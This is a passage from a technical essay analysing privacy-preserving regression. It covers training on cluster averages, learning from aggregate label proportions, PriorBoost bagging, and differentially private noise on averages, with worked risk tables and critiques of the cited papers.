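Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and g and h are two lists of random numbers. For a table of 1,000 people and 300 features, the lists contain 1,300 random numbers in total, compared with 300,000 in the table. For any number λ and any margin t, the probability that the optimum of the original problem is more than t away from λ is at most twice the corresponding probability for the simpler problem. So if the simpler problem's optimum converges to λ as the dataset grows, the original problem's optimum does too. A related result shows that the solutions to the two problems also behave alike.

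*Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022) states that Gordon's inequality requires a continuous function f and bounded sets of possible values for u and v. The convex version also requires that these sets have no gaps or dents, and that f is bowl-shaped in one argument and dome-shaped in the other. Least squares and many other methods of fitting a model have this shape.

In the simpler problem, only lengths and a few angles matter, so thousands of unknown coefficients reduce to a handful of numbers. As n grows, the length of h divided by √n settles at √(ψ_d − ψ_p), which is how this ratio enters the result. For cluster averages with enough training cases, the last step is to choose the number γ that minimises

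√(σ² + r_s² + γ²) − γ√(ψ_d − ψ_p),

where γ is the length of the error in the non-sensitive coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ² = (σ² + r_s²) × (ψ_d − ψ_p) / (1 − (ψ_d − ψ_p)),

which is the estimation error of 0.86 in the bank example. If ψ_d − ψ_p is above 1, the expression falls all the way to zero. The fit can then reproduce its training data exactly, and the minimum-norm rule determines which solution it chooses.

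### Simulations

Javanmard and Mirrokni checked the formulas on simulated data with 500 features, 200 of them sensitive, and three equally likely clusters. The centres had length 5 and were at right angles to each other, as the theory for few training cases requires. They drew the non-sensitive coefficients at random and scaled them to a chosen length. They built the sensitive coefficients by adding a part along the centres to a part at right angles to them, in proportions that set ρ to 0.3.

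They then varied the number of training cases and averaged the risk over 20 repetitions for each setting. One set of simulations fixed σ at 1 and r_ns at 2 and varied r_s from 0.5 to 4. Another fixed r_s at 1 and varied r_ns over the same range, and a third varied the noise. In all three sets, the average risks lay on the theoretical curves on both sides of the peaks. A few hundred training cases were enough for a close match, even though the theorems describe an infinitely large dataset.

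These results confirm the algebra and show that the limits are useful at realistic sizes. They do not test the theory's assumptions, because the simulated people came from the Gaussian mixture that the theory assumes. Features were uncorrelated within clusters, the true relationship was linear, and the learner received the true centre of every cluster.

### Misestimated clusters

A data holder normally has to work out the clusters from data and will put some people in the wrong one. Javanmard and Mirrokni therefore derived a bound on the additional risk. Take each person's true centre, subtract the centre that the data holder actually used, and arrange the differences in a table. The error rate δ is the spectral norm of this table, which is the most it can stretch any list of numbers of length 1, divided by √n. The bound is

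risk with estimated clusters ≤ risk with true clusters + Cδ,

where C is a constant that depends on the other quantities in the model. The bound applies in two situations:

- ψ_d − ψ_p is below 0.5 and δ is below √(1 − (ψ_d − ψ_p)) − √(ψ_d − ψ_p).
- ψ_d − ψ_p is above 2 and δ is below √(ψ_d − ψ_p − 1) − 1.

There is no guarantee between 0.5 and 2, on either side of the peak. Near the peak, small changes in the features can greatly change the fitted coefficients.

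The conditions are also strict in the bank example with 1,000 customers, where ψ_d − ψ_p is 0.3 and δ must be below 0.29. If the cluster centres have length 5 and are at right angles, swapping two customers between the same two clusters gives δ = 0.32, which is above the limit. A swap of two people in 1,000 would hardly change the fitted model, so the strictness is a weakness of the bound more than of look-alike clustering.

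Even a data holder who puts everyone in the right cluster does not know the true centres and can only release the average of each cluster's members, which differs from the true centre by chance. With p sensitive features and n_j members in cluster j, the squared distance between the average and the centre is about p/n_j, or about 0.6 for 200 features and 333 members. This distance does not disappear in the limit, because the number of features grows along with the cluster sizes.

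In the bound, δ is then about √ψ_p = 0.45, so the guarantee does not cover the example even with perfect memberships. But the effect is tiny when the centres are far apart. With centres of length 5, by direct calculation, using the members' averages raises the risk of 2.56 by less than 0.01. If the squared length of the centres were only about 0.6, chance would account for half the squared length of each average, and the formula would noticeably underestimate the risk.

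### Fixed K and small groups

Javanmard and Mirrokni conclude that, with enough training cases, the risk does not depend on the number or size of the clusters. Their theorem keeps the number of clusters K fixed as the number of training cases n grows, so every cluster grows in proportion to the dataset. If 1,000 customers are split into three equal clusters, each has about 333 members; with a million customers, each has about 333,000. The theorem therefore does not show that the minimum group size m can be raised without increasing prediction error.

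Data holders more often fix m at a small number such as 5 and let the number of clusters grow. A thousand customers in groups of five form 200 clusters, whose averages can point in 200 different directions, as many as there are sensitive features in the bank example. The regression then has 500 coefficients to estimate, the same number as with the raw data. With three clusters, it has only 303.

With groups of five and 300 non-sensitive features, the peak would also move from the theorem's 300 customers to 375. Those 375 customers would form 75 clusters, so the number of coefficients (75 + 300) would equal the number of cases.

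Smaller groups can also help, because their averages span more directions and can reveal more of the sensitive coefficients. Whether this outweighs the added error from estimating those coefficients depends on how the centres compare with the noise. We cannot determine this from the formulas, which describe a few very large clusters and give no curve of accuracy against m for groups of 5, 10 or 20.

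## When training on cluster averages beats training on the raw data

Javanmard and Mirrokni measure the effect of look-alike clustering on accuracy by the gain,

Δ = (risk after training on the raw data) / (risk after training on cluster averages).

A gain above 1 means that the model trained on cluster averages predicts better than the one trained on the raw data. Both models are minimum-norm least-squares fits with no further regularisation, and both predict from the raw features of new people. Which model predicts better depends first on how the number of features compares with the number of training cases.

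### More cases than features

When ψ_d is below 1, dividing the two risk formulas gives

Δ = [1/(1 − ψ_d)] / [(1 + SNR²)/(1 − ψ_d + ψ_p) − ρ SNR²].

The gain falls as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) rises. If the sensitive features have no effect on the outcome, the SNR is zero and the gain is (1 − ψ_d + ψ_p)/(1 − ψ_d), which is always above 1. Setting Δ = 1 gives the threshold at which the advantage ends:

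SNR² = ψ_p / [(1 − ψ_d)(1 − ρ(1 − ψ_d + ψ_p))].

Suppose the bank has 1,000 customers and 900 features, 500 of them sensitive, so that ψ_d = 0.9 and ψ_p = 0.5. Let σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3. The raw fit has a risk of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whatever the true coefficients are. Training on cluster averages has a risk of 1.67 + 1.37r_s². With no sensitive signal (r_s = 0), the raw fit's risk is about 6 times as high. The averages have the lower risk as long as the SNR, r_s/σ, is below about 2.47.

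More customers change the picture quickly. The table keeps the same 900 features and shows the risks for r_s = 1:

| Training cases | Risk, raw data | Risk, cluster averages | SNR below which averages win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.03 | 2.47 |
| 2,000 | 1.82 | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 1.71 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0 |

Doubling the number of customers reverses the result at r_s = 1. With unlimited data, the model trained on raw data learns every coefficient, so noise is its only source of error. The model trained on averages still has an extra error of (1 − ρ)r_s², here 0.7, from the sensitive coefficients that it cannot learn.

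For large datasets the threshold reduces to a simple rule. Averages win when

(1 − ρ)r_s² < pσ²/n.

The left side is the error from not knowing the hidden coefficients. The right side is the error from estimating p coefficients, each of which adds about σ²/n to the risk. Averaging therefore beats training on the raw data when the typical hidden coefficient is smaller than the error in its estimate. A bank with plenty of data would find few sensitive features with coefficients that small, or would have no reason to collect them.

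The threshold also rises with the number of sensitive features, because averaging then removes more coefficients from the fit. With 1,000 customers and 900 features, the threshold is 1.03 if 100 features are sensitive and 3.59 if all of them are. Better alignment also raises it, because the cluster averages then reveal more of the coefficients that matter. With 500 sensitive features, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the threshold from 2.31 to 3.30.

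### More features than cases, but fewer non-sensitive ones

In the second case, ψ_d is above 1 and ψ_d − ψ_p is below 1. The raw fit has too few cases to determine its coefficients, while the fit on averages still has enough. Javanmard and Mirrokni prove that the gain is at least 1, whatever the values of ρ, r_ns, μ and K, if

SNR² ≤ [1 + 1/(ψ_d − 1) − 1/(1 − φ)] / [1/(1 − φ) + 1/ψ_d − 1],

where φ again stands for ψ_d − ψ_p and the clusters are equally large. The right side is positive only when φ is below 1/ψ_d, or in terms of counts, when the number of features times the number of non-sensitive features is less than n². With 500 features, 300 of them non-sensitive, the theorem can therefore guarantee a gain only above 387 customers.

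The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to guarantee the result even for the least favourable values of the other quantities, including r_ns, the length of the non-sensitive coefficients. A larger r_ns raises the risk of the raw fit but, in this case, not the risk of the fit on averages, so when r_ns is large enough, training on averages gives lower risk at any SNR.

According to the theorem, the gain also rises with ρ and falls with μ²/K, which measures how far apart the clusters are. Distant clusters help the raw fit because the minimum-norm rule shrinks coefficients less along directions in which people differ a lot. Both claims about the gain are slightly too broad. The raw risk falls with μ²/K only once 1 + μ²/K exceeds ψ_d − 1, which is always true for ψ_d up to 2 but can fail for larger ψ_d. The proof that the gain rises with ρ works only where the gain is at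 least 1. Neither problem affects the SNR condition, which still holds for all values of the other parameters.

A model trained on cluster averages can have a gain above 1 and still predict poorly. Javanmard and Mirrokni plot the case ψ_d = 2, ψ_p = 1.7, σ = 1 and r_s = 0.5 with five clusters. The SNR is 0.5, below the theorem's limit of 0.78. With ρ = 0.3 and r_ns = 0.2, training on the raw data gives a risk between 2.11 and 2.15 as μ varies from 0 to 10, and training on the cluster averages gives a risk of 1.71, so the gain is about 1.25. But a model that dropped the non-sensitive features and used only the cluster averages would have a risk of about 1.2, as long as the clusters have distinct centres. The non-sensitive coefficients are so small here that estimating them adds far more error than it removes.

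### More non-sensitive features than cases

When ψ_d − ψ_p is above 1, neither fit has enough cases. As r_ns grows, the gain approaches

(1 − 1/ψ_d) / (1 − 1/(ψ_d − ψ_p)),

which is above 1. Each fit can recover only part of the non-sensitive signal, and the fit on averages recovers more because it spreads the same number of cases over fewer columns.

Whether training on cluster averages is more accurate depends on which features carry the signal. With ψ_d = 4, ψ_p = 2, σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.3, μ = 5, five clusters and r_s = 0.5, the formulas give a break-even point of r_ns ≈ 1. At r_ns = 2 the gain is 1.30, and its limit is 1.5. If r_ns stays at 2 and r_s varies, training on the averages is more accurate until r_s is also about 1, which is an SNR of 10. Javanmard and Mirrokni describe this as a gain at low SNR, but a sensitive signal with a hundred times the variance of the noise is weak only in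 comparison with the non-sensitive signal.

For a fixed set of features, the better choice can alternate between averages and raw data as the dataset grows. The bank in the earlier example had 500 features, 200 of them sensitive, with r_s = 1 and r_ns = 2. By the same formulas, averages predict slightly better below 78 customers. Raw data predict better from 78 to about 418 customers, where the averages have their own error peak. Averages predict better again from about 418 to 743, around the raw fit's error peak at 500, and raw data predict better at every size above 743. At 420 customers, the theorem guarantees a gain from averaging only up to an SNR of 0.91, but averages still predict better at an SNR of 1 because the non-sensitive signal is strong.

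### Averaging as regularisation

Javanmard and Mirrokni interpret these gains as a form of regularisation. Personal deviations in the sensitive features contribute a term z_s · θ_s to the outcome, with variance r_s². A learner trained on the raw data fits this term, including deviations that match the noise in the training outcomes only by chance. Averaging removes the deviations, so the learner can't fit them. They argue that at low SNR the term is of the same order as the noise, and removing it prevents overfitting.

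The personal deviations are not noise, however. They affect the outcomes of new people in the same way as those of the training customers, and the learner pays for ignoring them. For the 1,000 customers with 900 features and r_s = 1, the two risks break down as follows:

| Source of error | Raw data | Cluster averages |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the new outcome | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sensitive coefficients that the data cannot reveal | 0 | 0.70 |
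| Estimation error | 9.00 | 1.33 |
| Total | 10.00 | 3.03 |

Averaging adds 0.70 to the error and removes 7.67. At the threshold of 2.47, the two methods tie even though the deviations contribute about six times as much variance to the outcome as the noise does. The deviations contain a lot of useful information, but a least-squares fit with 900 coefficients and 1,000 cases cannot use it without adding as much error as it removes.

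Averaging is a crude regulariser because it removes the deviations completely and leaves the coefficients of the non-sensitive features unrestricted. Standard methods let the learner adjust the strength of the restriction to the data, but here the privacy requirement sets it. Smaller groups weaken the restriction because they leave more coefficients to estimate.

### The logistic experiment

Javanmard and Mirrokni also simulated a nonlinear model. As in the linear case, training on the cluster averages gave a lower risk than training on the raw data when r_s was small, and the advantage disappeared as r_s grew. Each person's outcome was the number of successes in 1,000 trials. The probability of success was a logistic function of the weighted sum of the person's features plus random noise with standard deviation 1. There were 200 training cases, 180 features and three clusters, with μ = 5,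 ρ = 0.3 and r_ns = 2. For each of ten values of r_s from 0.1 to 1.9, they fitted one logistic model to the raw data and another to the averages, computed the risk of each on 50,000 test cases, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than its heading, "Beyond linear models", suggests. With 180 features for 200 cases, ψ_d is 0.9, close to the value at which an unregularised fit performs worst. The outcomes are also unusually informative. For a person with an even chance of success, 1,000 trials are enough to estimate the log-odds (the scale on which the model is linear) to within about 0.06, which is far smaller than the disturbance of 1. The task is therefore close to a linear regression on the log-odds.

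Most real classification tasks have a single yes-or-no outcome for each person. With 180 features and 200 such outcomes, some weighted sum of the features would almost certainly separate every yes from every no, so the coefficients of an unregularised logistic fit would grow without limit. An analyst would have to regularise the fit to the raw data before comparing it with the fit to cluster averages.

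### What a better method can do with the raw data

A data holder with the raw data and the clusters can compute the averages and train the second model on them, so the best method for raw data cannot do worse than the best method for averages. A gain above 1 therefore shows only that unregularised least squares uses the raw data badly.

The usual remedy is ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

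Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σθ_j².

The penalty λ keeps the coefficients small. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum-norm fit. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, observe that the peak in the risk appears mostly in models with no regularisation or too little. They prove that with the best λ, more training cases never increase the expected risk of ridge regression, provided that the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The best penalty in this setting is dσ²/r², where r² is the squared length of all the coefficients, and the risk is then

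σ² + E[Σ_i σ²/(s_i² + dσ²/r²)].

Each s_i measures how much the training data vary in one of d directions. Adding a training case can increase an s_i but never reduce it, so it cannot increase any term in the sum.

The effect is large. With 500 features, no clusters, σ = 1 and r² = 5, the limiting formulas of Hastie and colleagues give these risks:

| Training cases | Least squares | Ridge with the best penalty |
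|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 500 | unbounded | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The learner doesn't know the best penalty in advance but can choose it by cross-validation, predicting each training case from a model fitted to the others and keeping the penalty with the smallest error. Hastie and colleagues prove that for independent features and coefficients with no preferred direction, this achieves the same risk in the limit as knowing the best penalty.

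Neither result covers the clustered population exactly, because shared centres make features correlated across the population. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that their theorem extends to correlated normal features, and their numerical checks are consistent with this, but they also constructed a case with uneven noise in which tuned ridge regression gets worse with more data. Hastie and colleagues found that the best penalty can approach zero when many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities that determine the outcome, and there are far more features than cases. An unregularised fit to the raw data is then a reasonable baseline, but a poor one near the peak.

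### One penalty or two

Averaging can still beat training on the raw data with ordinary ridge regression. Suppose the sensitive features have no effect and r_ns is 2. With 1,000 customers and 900 features, the best single penalty reduces the raw risk from 10 to 2.40, but averaging reduces it to 1.67. Averaging does better here because it removes only useless coefficients and does not shrink the useful ones, while a single penalty shrinks them all.

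A learner with the raw data can make the same distinction. Ignatiadis and Lolas (2020), in *σ-Ridge*, study ridge regression with a separate penalty for each group of features, such as gene activity and clinical measurements. In the notation used here, the best penalties are

pσ²/r_s² for the sensitive features and (d − p)σ²/r_ns² for the others.

As the signal in the sensitive features vanishes, their penalty grows without limit and they drop out of the model. Choosing several penalties by trial and error is slow, so Ignatiadis and Lolas estimate them all from a single guess at the noise level, which they choose by cross-validation. They prove that in the limit this method predicts as well as the best possible set of penalties, and it takes no longer to compute than ridge regression with one penalty.

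The next table compares all these methods for 1,000 customers, 900 features (500 sensitive), σ = 1, r_ns = 2 and no clusters. Without clusters, averaging amounts to deleting the sensitive features. The ridge figures are limits with the best penalties.

| r_s | Raw, least squares | Averages, least squares | Raw, one penalty | Averages, one penalty | Raw, two penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.67 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
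| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.08 | 2.45 | 1.88 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.33 | 2.59 | 2.90 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 8.33 | 3.04 | 6.59 | 3.03 |

Averaging improves accuracy in every row when we compare the first two columns, but in none when we compare the last two. In the second comparison, averaging leaves the risk unchanged when the sensitive features are irrelevant, raises it by about 4% at r_s = 0.5 and 28% at r_s = 1, and more than doubles it at r_s = 2.

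The apparent gain also depends on the sensitive features being weak predictors. Data holders classify a feature as sensitive because disclosing it could harm someone, whether or not it predicts well. Income, for example, is sensitive and probably one of the best predictors of spending. If the 500 sensitive features carried most of the signal and the other 400 carried little, then by the same arithmetic averaging would reduce accuracy for any learner who regularises.

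### A fair comparison

To measure how anonymity affects accuracy, a researcher would have to tune both models equally well, for example by cross-validation with separate penalties for sensitive and non-sensitive features. The raw-data model should also be given the cluster assignments, since the other model uses them. A third model trained without the sensitive features would show whether the averages improve predictions, because deleting those columns brings the same gain when r_s is close to zero. The comparison should use clusters of the size the data holder intends to release. Javanmard and Mirrokni compared only the two unregularised fits, with a few large clusters.

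Their result still shows that, contrary to a common assumption, removing individual values from the training data need not make predictions worse than those of ordinary least squares, the default in most statistical software. An analyst who would have applied that method to 900 raw features loses no accuracy by receiving averages instead, as long as the sensitive signal is below the threshold. In the last table, averages without any tuning even beat a well-tuned ridge regression with one penalty, a stronger baseline than many analysts use, up to an r_s of about 0.7.

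How much this advantage matters depends on what the recipient would otherwise have done with the raw data. With nearly as many features as cases, a competent analyst would regularise, so the accuracy lost by averaging should be measured between two tuned models, one trained on each version of the data. The data holder has both versions and can estimate this loss by cross-validation before releasing anything.

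## Averaging the outcome and adding noise to the averages

Look-alike clustering leaves every outcome exact, so it gives no protection when the outcome is itself sensitive, such as a purchase or a medical test result. In that case, the data holder can instead keep the features exact and release only the average outcome of each group, called a bag. If every bag has at least m members, at least m people share each released average.

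Apple's SKAdNetwork, which reports to advertisers how well their adverts work, follows this approach. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that an advertiser might learn that 10% of the people who saw an advert installed the app, but not which people. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting task. The website that shows the adverts has a list of clicks and the number of purchases that followed, but to set prices in automated auctions, it needs the probability that each click leads to a purchase.

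### Two ways to fit the averages

A loss is the quantity that a learner minimises during training. Let ȳ_a be the average outcome in bag a, f_i the model's prediction for person i, and f̄_a the average prediction in the bag. The bag-level loss compares averages with averages:

L_bag = (m/n) Σ_a (ȳ_a − f̄_a)².

The instance-level loss compares each person's prediction with the bag's average outcome:

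L_ins = (1/n) Σ_a Σ_{i in a} (ȳ_a − f_i)².

To see how they are related, write ȳ_a − f_i as (ȳ_a − f̄_a) + (f̄_a − f_i), square it and add up over the bag. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves

L_ins = L_bag + (1/n) Σ_a Σ_{i in a} (f_i − f̄_a)².

The extra term is the variance of the predictions within bags. It contains no outcomes and penalises any model that predicts different outcomes for people in the same bag, so Javanmard, Chen and colleagues interpret it as a form of regularisation. They print a different constant in front of the term, which does not affect their argument.

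Suppose the bank releases its six customers' exact incomes but only the average spending of each age group, 14 for the younger and 24 for the older. Minimising the bag-level loss gives the same line as the look-alike table, with a slope of 0.29. Minimising the instance-level loss gives a slope of 0.24, which is 0.29 multiplied by 82%, the share of the income variation that lies between the groups. If the bank had formed bags of three at random from a large population, that share would be only about a third, and the instance-level slope would be about a third of the bag-level slope.

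### When each loss predicts better

Javanmard, Chen and colleagues worked out the risk of both methods for a linear model with random bags and independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. Let r be the length of the coefficient vector, σ² the noise variance and c = n/d the number of training cases per feature. Leaving out the noise in the new person's outcome, the limiting risks are

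bag-level: mσ² / (c − m), provided c > m;

instance-level: r²(1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/m + 1/(m(c − 1))) + σ² / (m(c − 1)).

The bag-level fit is unbiased. Averaging over a bag divides the variance of both the features and the noise by m, so each bag provides as much information as one ordinary case, and the learner effectively has n/m cases instead of n. In the instance-level formula, the first term is the squared bias from shrinking the coefficients, and the second is the variance.

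With 1,000 customers in bags of five and 100 features per customer, c = 10 and m = 5. The bag-level risk is σ², and the instance-level risk is 0.658r² + 0.022σ². The instance-level loss therefore gives better predictions when r²/σ² is below 55/37, or about 1.49. This agrees with the paper's lemma, but the sentence introducing the lemma reverses the two cases.

With r = σ = 1, the bag-level risk is 1.00 and the instance-level risk is 0.68, compared with 0.11 for a fit to individual outcomes. Predicting the same average for everyone would also give 1.00, so using the 100 features doesn't reduce the risk of the bag-level fit. With r = 2, the bag-level risk is still 1.00 and the instance-level risk rises to 2.65.

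More data favours the bag-level loss. With 10,000 customers and r = σ = 1, its risk falls to 0.05, while the instance-level risk falls only to 0.64. With random bags, the instance-level fit stays biased even with unlimited data, because it recovers only 1/m of each coefficient.

A learner can also compromise between the two losses by multiplying the variance term by a weight between 0 (the bag-level loss) and 1 (the instance-level loss), chosen by cross-validation. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues tried this with a neural network that predicted Boston house prices from 13 features, training 20 models for each weight. The best weight was 0 for bags of 80 homes, 1 for bags of 240, and somewhere in between for intermediate bag sizes. The dataset has only 506 homes, so bags of 240 leave at most two average prices to learn from. The strongest regularisation did best there because a model can hardly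 learn more from two averages than the general price level.

### Accuracy depends on the number of bags

The bag-level loss has a flaw that matters when no model in the chosen family is exactly right. Let e be the model's error for one person. The individual squared error is, on average,

(mean of e)² + var(e),

but for the average error of a random bag of m people it is

(mean of e)² + var(e)/m.

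The bag-level loss therefore gives too little weight to errors that differ between people. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, correct this by multiplying only the varying part by m. If ȳ and f̄ are the averages over everyone, the corrected loss for one bag is

m((ȳ_a − ȳ) − (f̄_a − f̄))² + (ȳ − f̄)².

On average, this equals the squared error for individuals. The same was true of earlier corrections, but their estimates became noisier in proportion to the bag size, while this correction's estimates do not.

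Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that the number of people needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the bag size m, and that no method can do better in general. Ten thousand people in random bags of ten therefore give about the same accuracy as a thousand people with individual outcomes, which matches the linear formula.

They compared the corrected loss with four others on yes-or-no versions of four standard datasets, using bags of up to 512 examples. The corrected loss gave the highest accuracy at every bag size, and its advantage was largest with big bags and short training runs. Predictions were still useful with moderate bags. With 64 photographs per bag, models trained with any of the losses distinguished animals from machines with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for always answering "animal".

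Applebaum and colleagues extended the correction to nearly any loss for yes-or-no outcomes, including the log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Their method uses the fact that any such loss can be written as f₁ + y f₂, where y is 0 or 1 and f₁ and f₂ depend only on the prediction. The learner can calculate f₁ and f₂ for everyone, so it is missing only the covariance between f₂ and y. In random bags, the covariance between the bag averages of f₂ and y is 1/m times the covariance between the individual values, so multiplying by m recovers the individual covariance.

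In the experiments, the ordinary bag-level loss did best in small bags, and the corrected loss did better in large ones on every dataset except MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A test on a stream of advertising clicks from the company Criteo showed the same pattern. With bags of 2,048 examples, no method learned anything useful on the four standard datasets. MNIST's 60,000 training images fill only 29 bags of that size.

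In *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) combine bag-level and individual training. Their method guesses a category for each person so that the guesses in every bag match the reported proportions. It then trains the model on both the guesses and the proportions. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods across datasets and bag sizes. To make its guesses, the method uses the averages and exact features, which together give a learner some evidence about who had which outcome.

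### Choosing who shares a bag

Random bags mix people with very different outcomes. If everyone in a bag had nearly the same expected outcome, the average would be a good substitute for each individual value, and the instance-level loss would cause little bias. Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni (2024) show in *PriorBoost* that minimising an upper bound on the error leads to the problem of putting people into groups of at least m so that expected outcomes vary as little as possible within groups. Because each person has only one expected outcome, the data holder can sort people by that number and find the best places to cut the list, as in microaggregation of a single attribute.

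The expected outcomes are unknown at the start, so the PriorBoost algorithm estimates them in stages:

1. Split the training cases into equal parts.
2. Put the first part into random bags, obtain the average outcomes and fit a model.
3. Use that model to predict outcomes for the next part, sort by prediction and cut the list into bags.
4. Obtain the averages for these bags, fit a new model to this part alone and repeat until no parts remain.

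The learner never receives an individual outcome. Sorting by predictions also avoids the bias that sorting by actual outcomes causes in classical regression, because the predictions depend only on features and on other people's data.

In a simulated linear regression with 8 features, about a million cases and 256 stages, PriorBoost matched the test error of training on individual outcomes for every bag size up to 64. With random bags, the error rose as the bags grew. A variant that kept training on the early, poorly sorted bags improved more slowly and ended with a higher error. The results for yes-or-no outcomes were similar.

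The comparison with random bags is less favourable to PriorBoost than it looks, because both methods used the instance-level loss. With random bags of 64, this loss shrinks every coefficient to about 1/64 of its true value, however many cases there are. The bag-level loss doesn't have this bias. By the formula above, applying it to the same million cases in random bags of 64 would give an error of about 0.000005, against a noise variance of 0.01. With so many cases per feature, switching to the bag-level loss would have solved the problem without any sorting. The instance-level loss is more practical in large systems that train on a continuous stream, since the learner doesn't need to process all members of a bag together.

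Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning*, asked which bags are best for the bag-level loss and found that the outcomes are irrelevant to the choice. Their bound on the error is lowest when the bags' average features vary about equally in every direction. They recommend k-means clustering of the features as a practical approximation. In simulations with 50,000 cases, 32 features and 15 repetitions, the average squared errors of the coefficients were:

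| How the bags were formed | Bags of 10 | Bags of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means on features | 0.0082 | 0.0392 |
| At random | 0.0099 | 0.0423 |
| k-means on outcomes | 0.0458 | 0.0629 |

Clustering by features was only slightly better than random bags, and for bags of 50 the difference is within chance variation. This is expected from Aggarwal's argument about distances, since with 32 independent features a person's nearest neighbours are not much closer than anyone else. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the sizes of the errors, because exact least squares on 5,000 random bags should have an error of about 0.0016 in this set-up, well below the reported 0.0099.

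Sorting people by outcome, as PriorBoost does, also reduces privacy. The more similar the outcomes in a bag are, the more closely the bag's average reveals each person's outcome, as with tight clusters of incomes.

### Adding noise to bag averages

The data holder can add random noise to the averages to limit what they reveal. The usual goal is label differential privacy, which applies the definition of differential privacy only to changes in one person's outcome, so it does not protect the features.

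Suppose outcomes lie in a range of width B. If the bags do not overlap and nobody's outcome affects who is in which bag, one person can change only one average, by at most B/m. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) with scale B/(mε) then gives a guarantee of ε. With bags of 50, the noise is one-fiftieth of what it would be for individual outcomes. Both papers on which Javanmard is first author take this approach, but for outcomes between −L and L they set the largest change at L/m when it is actually 2L/m, so their noise guarantees only 2ε. Their scale is correct for outcomes coded as 0 or 1.

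Less noise per average does not automatically mean better predictions, because larger bags also leave fewer averages. For the bag-level loss and random bags, including the Laplace noise changes the risk to

(mσ² + 2B²/ε²) / (c − m).

This always rises with m, so bags of one are best. For the instance-level loss, the noise adds 2B²/(m²ε²(c − 1)) to the risk, which falls quickly as bags grow while the bias rises. The table gives the risks for 100 features, r = σ = 1, ε = 1 and outcomes limited to a range of 8, ignoring the small effect of that limit:

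| Bag size | 1,000 cases, bag-level | 1,000 cases, instance-level | 100,000 cases, bag-level | 100,000 cases, instance-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 3.9 | 0.130 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 26.6 | 1.2 | 0.134 | 0.645 |
| 20 | too few bags | 0.95 | 0.151 | 0.903 |

With 1,000 cases, training with the instance-level loss gives far more accurate predictions with bags of 20 than with individual outcomes. But predicting the same value for everyone would give a risk of 1, so the larger bags help mainly by shrinking the coefficients almost to zero. A learner could shrink them directly with ridge regression. With the best penalty, the risk would be 0.93 for individual noisy outcomes and 0.94 for bags of 20, according to the limiting formula.

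The columns for 100,000 cases are more useful to a data holder. With the bag-level loss, going from individual outcomes to bags of 20 raises the risk by a sixth, from 0.129 to 0.151. Without the Laplace noise, the same change would raise it twentyfold, from 0.001 to 0.020. If the holder has to add this much noise anyway, averaging outcomes first reduces accuracy only slightly and adds m-anonymity.

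Javanmard, Chen and colleagues looked for the best bag size between 1 and 5. When the weight on the variance term was small, individual outcomes were best, and above a certain weight the best size jumped to five. When they chose the weight and the bag size together, the best combination was the instance-level loss with bags of five, the largest size they allowed. Their formula can't be used to find the size at which larger bags stop helping, because it lets the permitted range of outcomes widen as the dataset grows. In the limit, the Laplace noise far outweighs the bias, and the bias drops out of the formula.

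Sorted bags change the trade-off because they keep the bias small. In the PriorBoost experiments on yes-or-no outcomes, larger bags gave better predictions at every privacy level. With bags of 64, the loss was close to its noise-free value when ε was 0.3 or more. With random bags and the same instance-level loss, larger bags made predictions worse. In another experiment, with ε = 1 and 64 features, the best bag size for PriorBoost grew with the number of training cases.

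Agarwal and colleagues warn that if a data holder forms bags from actual outcomes, bag membership can itself reveal those outcomes. The holder then has to make the grouping private too, for example by adding noise to each outcome before clustering, which uses up part of the privacy budget. Agarwal and colleagues criticise PriorBoost for offering no formal guarantee for such bags. PriorBoost does not need one when every average it uses is noisy, because each person's outcome enters only one average and the algorithm formed that person's bag from other people's noisy averages. Later steps only process data that is already protected.

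### Microaggregation before noise

The same idea can protect a whole table instead of just the outcomes. *Enhancing data utility in differential privacy via microaggregation-based k-anonymity*, published in 2014, proposed averaging similar records and then adding noise to the averages. However, the groups depend on the values being protected. With MDAV, changing one record can rearrange all the groups, so the averages could change by much more than B/m.

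*Utility-Preserving Differentially Private Data Releases Via Individual Ranking Microaggregation* (Sánchez, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) summarises the 2014 method, which solves this with "insensitive" microaggregation. The data holder arranges all records in a fixed order and cuts the list into groups of m. Changing one record then replaces at most one member of each group. The groups are less compact than MDAV's, so the averages lose more detail.

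One change can still affect every group. Suppose the bank's lowest earner goes from 30 to 90 thousand. The sorted incomes were 30, 36, 42 and 60, 66, 84, and they become 36, 42, 60 and 66, 84, 90. Both averages rise by 10. In general, n/m averages can each change by B/m, where B is now the largest possible distance between two records, so the noise needs a scale of

nB / (m²ε).

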